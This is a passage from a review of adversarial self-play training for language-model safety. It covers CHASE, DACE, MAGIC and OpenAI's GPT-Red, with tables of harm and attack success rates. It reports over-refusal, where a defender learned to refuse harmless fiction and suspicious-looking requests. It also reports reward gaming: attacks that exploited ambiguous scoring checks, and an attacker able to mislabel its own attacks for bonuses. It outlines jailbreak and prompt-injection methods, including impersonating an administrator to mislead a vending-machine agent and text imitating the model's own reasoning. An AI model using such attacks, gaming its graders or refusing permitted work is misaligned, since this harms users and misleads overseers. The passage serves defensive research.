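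In the next cycle, they trained the attacker further against the new defender and used its successful attacks to train the defender again. They tested each defender on 200 harmful requests with five attack methods not used in its training. PAIR has a language model revise an attack after reading the target's replies, and TAP is a branching version of PAIR. The other three were a genetic search called AutoDAN, persuasion techniques, and translation into languages with little training data. The harm score is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. The PAIR row averages the two sets of requests.

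| | Before training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score, five held-out methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Harm score, PAIR only | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| CHASE attacker: attempts not refused | | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| CHASE attacker: harm score | | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The defender refused the attacker less often in each cycle, but the average harm score of the answers it gave instead of refusing fell from about 0.92 in cycle 1 to 0.29 in cycle 3. Counting only refusals would have made the defender seem to be getting worse.

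The third defender did less well against attackers that adapted to it. PAIR, which reacts to the target's replies, still got past it on more than half of the requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't train a fourth attacker against the third defender, so the 0.115 comes entirely from existing methods.

Robustness also reduced the model's usefulness. After cycle 1, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44% of the 250 XSTest requests that look suspicious but are harmless. It complied with only 8% of the safe questions set in games or fiction. The attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, so the defender had learned to refuse fiction, much as Ma and Ying's network learned texture instead of shape. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Some of the fall in harm scores may therefore have come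 from the model giving poorer answers to everything. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these results only for cycle 1, so we don't know whether the model became even less useful as its robustness improved in cycles 2 and 3.

### A stronger attacker can produce a weaker defender

Markasserithodi and colleagues also repeated the first cycle with successful PAIR attacks in place of rewrites from their own CHASE attacker. PAIR was the stronger attacker against the original Llama, getting past it on about 90% of requests with a harm score of 0.67, compared with 51% and 0.47 for CHASE.

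The defender trained on PAIR's attacks resisted PAIR much better than the CHASE defender did. But on the four methods that neither defender had trained on, the mean harm score was 0.39 for the PAIR-trained defender, 0.21 for the CHASE defender, and 0.43 for the original model. Training on PAIR's stronger attacks therefore gave almost no protection against other methods. Kaushik and colleagues had found something similar with human writers, whose successful attacks made worse training data than a random sample of everything they wrote.

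Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the result to the attacker's freedom to find its own disguises. But the experiment compares only two sources of attacks, so it is stronger evidence that the source matters than that this freedom is the reason.

### Attackers that stop exploring

An attacker that finds one reliable trick has little reason to look for others, and the defender then sees only that trick. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call this strategy collapse. They measure it by sorting attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack, such as role play, technical jargon or false claims of authority. If $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell $b$, the attacker has collapsed when

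$$\frac{-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b}{\ln 120}<\tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$. The left side is 1 if the attacks fill all 120 cells evenly and 0 if they all fall in one.

Yu and colleagues compare DACE with MAGIC, an earlier 2026 method by several of the same researchers. MAGIC trains the attacker with the defender frozen, then the defender with the attacker frozen, and repeats. It stores no old attacks, so each player trains only against the latest version of the other, as in Balcan and colleagues' linear game. But each turn lasts only a few training steps, which should make large swings less likely.

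To see what the attackers had learned, Yu and colleagues tried them on four models that neither had trained against.

| Attacker | Average success on four other models |
|---|---|
| No attack training | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was worse than a model with no attack training. It succeeded less than 4% of the time against its own defender, so it may have had few successes left to learn from. Narrow tactics are a less clear explanation. In the last 15 steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of the grid's cells and DACE's covered 88%, but their entropy ratios, as given in the definition, were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72.

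DACE prevents collapse by giving the attacker a bonus for attacks in cells that have few. Suppose a grid has four cells, which hold 7, 1, 1 and 1 attacks. Another attack in the first cell makes the distribution less even and earns no bonus. An attack in any other cell evens out the distribution as much as one attack can, so it earns the full bonus of 1. The bonus is halved if the attack fails, so the attacker can't do well just by being unusual.

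The attacker labels each of its own attacks with a cell, so it could collect bonuses by mislabelling them. Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training, and its labels matched the attacker's on both kind of harm and style at least 94% of the time.

### Measuring what a defender forgets

The same paper defines forgetting between steps $t_0$ and $t$ as a rise in the average success of old attacks:

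$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

Here $H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that fooled the defender at step $t_0$, and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the chance that attack $x$ works on the defender at step $t$.

This formula misses much of what we would call forgetting. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time when the attacker finds it, 5% of the time after the defender has trained on it, and 60% of the time at the end. The defender has lost most of the resistance it gained, but $F$ compares only the start and the end, so the result is −20 percentage points, which counts as an improvement. A better measure would start from the attacks that some intermediate defender withstood.

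Yu and colleagues' experiment is more informative than the formula. They took 4,000 attacks stored around step 100, 200 or 300 and replayed them against the final defender from the same run. In a run without replay of old attacks during training, the success rates were 24.5%, 20.1% and 12.8%, so the oldest attacks worked best. If the defender had kept everything it learned, we would expect the oldest attacks to work worst, because the attacker was weakest early on. In the full system, which replays old attacks during training, the rates were 7.3%, 7.8% and 8.1%. The results don't show whether the defender forgot how to resist the successful attacks or never learned to, and there was only one run of each kind. They are still the most direct evidence in these studies that a language model can become more vulnerable to old attacks and that replaying a pool of them can prevent this.

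### How DACE decides which attacks to keep

Howe and colleagues kept every attack in their growing pool. DACE drops those that seem to have stopped working. For each stored attack it keeps a count of successes, $s$, and a count of refusals, $f$, and estimates the threat as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack enters the pool with $s=1$ and $f=0$. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that recent evidence weighs more than old evidence. It removes the attack after a replay if $\hat p$ is below 0.45 and the counts total more than 2. The table shows an attack that succeeds once and then meets a refusal in each of the next two rounds.

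| Event | $s$ | $f$ | $s+f$ | Estimated threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Next round, replayed and refused | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| Round after that, refused again | 0.81 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 0.38 |

DACE keeps the attack after one refusal, because its estimate is above 0.45 and its total is below 2. After a second refusal, the attack meets both conditions for removal and DACE drops it. One appendix puts the earliest possible removal later, but the formula and another appendix both put it at two refusals.

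Each replay is a fairly careful test, because the defender responds four times and the attack counts as refused only if all four responses are safe. An attack that works on 20% of tries would survive two such replays about 83% of the time. One that works on 5% of tries would survive about a third of the time, although a persistent user could still succeed by trying it repeatedly. Dropping an attack leaves its cell of the grid open, so the attacker may find it again.

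DACE chooses which stored attacks to replay by drawing a random number for each one from a probability distribution centred on its estimated threat, then taking the 32 attacks with the highest draws. The distribution is wider when there is less evidence about an attack, so an attack with little evidence sometimes gets a high draw and is tested again, even if its estimate is mediocre. The defender trains on these 32 attacks and 64 new ones.

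The amount of replay is small for a pool this large. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps, with 32 replays per step, make 4,800 replays, and the pool can hold 4,000 attacks. When the pool is nearly full, most attacks will be replayed once or not at all, so the rule for dropping attacks may matter less than the rule for choosing which ones to replay.

Safety Self-Play, another 2026 method, also replays old attacks. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranks them by the judge's latest score plus a bonus that depends on how often each has been replayed. One lucky refusal can therefore push a dangerous attack far down the list, and an attack tried once can look the same as one tried ten times. These objections are reasonable, but Yu and colleagues did not test DACE against Safety Self-Play, so there is no evidence here that DACE's more elaborate rule works better.

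### What the pool and the grid each contribute

Yu and colleagues removed parts of DACE one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with each version. The second column gives the success rate of 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Grid cells filled at step 300 | Attacks from step 100 that fooled the final defender |
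|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |
| No replay pool | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| No reward for neglected cells | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |

The two reduced versions score equally well on WildJailbreak but have different faults. Without the pool, the attacker still covers the grid, but old attacks start working again. The version without the reward still resists old attacks, but its defender faces attacks from only a third of the grid. A developer could not tell which fault a model had from the overall success rate alone.

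A version with the pool but no grid scored 17.8%, only 2 points better than MAGIC's 19.8%. MAGIC's results differed by about 1.6 points between runs, so the pool on its own may have helped very little. It seems to help mainly when the attacks in it are diverse.

### A judge that both players trained on

DACE's 6.8% comes from Qwen3Guard, the same judge that supplied the rewards during training. Yu and colleagues also scored the models with two other judges and got quite different results.

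| Judge | Before training | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

About a quarter of the attacks still worked under both new judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE's advantage over MAGIC on this test was only half a point. DACE did better than MAGIC on nearly all the other tests under both judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

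Yu and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates to the defender having trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts. Another of their results suggests that this is only part of the reason, since Qwen3Guard still scored a defender trained on WildGuard's rewards instead at 7.4%. Qwen3Guard may be lenient towards the kind of answers that safety-trained models give.

New attackers were also far more successful than the one used in training. When Yu and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, each defender held its own round's attacker to a success rate of 3.4% or less, and attackers from earlier rounds to 1.9% or less. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack program that builds up a library of strategies, succeeded on 42.8% of requests against the finished Qwen defender, down from 75.0% before training. DACE had trained only on single messages, and attacks spread over several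 turns of conversation succeeded on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9%.

DACE avoided CHASE's main drawback, which was refusing safe requests. Yu and colleagues also trained the Llama model that CHASE used, and it complied with 89% of the safe requests in XSTest, down from 91% before training. The CHASE defender complied with 44%. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. DACE's attacker also writes harmless requests that look dangerous, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

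### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI has run the loop on a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. The paper's results are OpenAI's own measurements of its own models.

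OpenAI built most of the training tasks from ordinary ones, such as searching the web, answering email or writing code. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a place where an attacker could realistically insert something, and a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting files.
2. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. Check that the final attack keeps to the rules, and give it a score of 0 if it doesn't.
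4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the task.
6. Update both.

The attacker may change only one tool result, such as a single web page, or a few unimportant files. This limit serves as a perturbation budget. Without it, the attacker could rewrite the user's instructions and win without exposing any weakness. The defender must also finish its task, because otherwise it could resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads.

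In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders, including models that were especially robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack beats all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. Tseng and colleagues had proposed populations of opponents for Go for much the same purpose.

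To check that the attacker tailored its attacks to each defender, OpenAI trained an early version of it against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had tailored them. Na and colleagues, by contrast, wanted attacks that transfer, to train a new network on. Weak transfer is a good sign that OpenAI's attacker adapts to its target, but it also means that attacks on one model may do less to protect the next.

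### Testing attackers against earlier and later defenders

OpenAI also studied a smaller run on direct injections, in which a user's message is written to override instructions that rank above it. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to cancel earlier instructions and only later produced text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own.

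Wallace and colleagues then tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every defender, both older and newer, so the attacker kept its old skills as it gained new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender, and its attacks were more likely to become repetitive.

The defender's average robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily over the run, and ended higher than when the defender trained against a fixed attacker model, even one that could revise its drafts. Angioni and colleagues showed with image classifiers that an average can rise while some old attacks start working again. The steady rise is therefore some evidence against forgetting, but replaying stored attacks, as Yu and colleagues did, would have been a stronger test.

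Some of the attacks exploited the scoring instead of the defender. In the direct-injection tasks, a program often checks whether the defender broke a rule. The attacker learned to write requests for which a sensible answer fails the check because the rule is ambiguous. These examples are the teacher's errors, and a defender that trains on them learns to satisfy the checking program.

### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

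OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it first, did about as well as the human attackers. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best. OpenAI notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

On ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, it and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut a price to the minimum, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

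### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI has used earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, its latest model when the paper appeared, it used attacks from GPT-Red itself, which had learned to attack earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
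|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | Resisted all, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

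The last row shows the largest change, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. The smaller run is better evidence that a trained attacker helps, because OpenAI changed only the attacker in that run.

The perfect score on human attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 to fool other models. A fixed set of old attacks is an easy test for a new model.

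The 4% comes from a harder test, since GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. The Go defenders also did well against the previous round's attacker, which they had trained against, but they usually lost to the next one. An even harder test would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how quickly its success rate recovers. OpenAI should be able to measure this, since it plans to keep training stronger attackers against its newer models.

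The first row also shows that almost half of the attacks on the hardest of those tests succeeded against GPT-5.6. The success rate in ordinary use would be lower, because OpenAI selected some of the attacks for their strength and notes that grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests. The tests also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards. However, OpenAI says it measured whether GPT-5.6 refuses too much but gives no figures, and CHASE's results show how much excessive refusal can matter.

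GPT-Red has had less training on attacks hidden in images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues provide a limited outside check on jailbreaks. They tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, on 320 harmful requests. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10.0% of them when an ordinary model wrote its attacks, and on 20.9% when DACE's attacker did. A filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked the most blatant prompts, and Yu and colleagues counted those as failed attacks, so attacks may succeed more often against the model alone.
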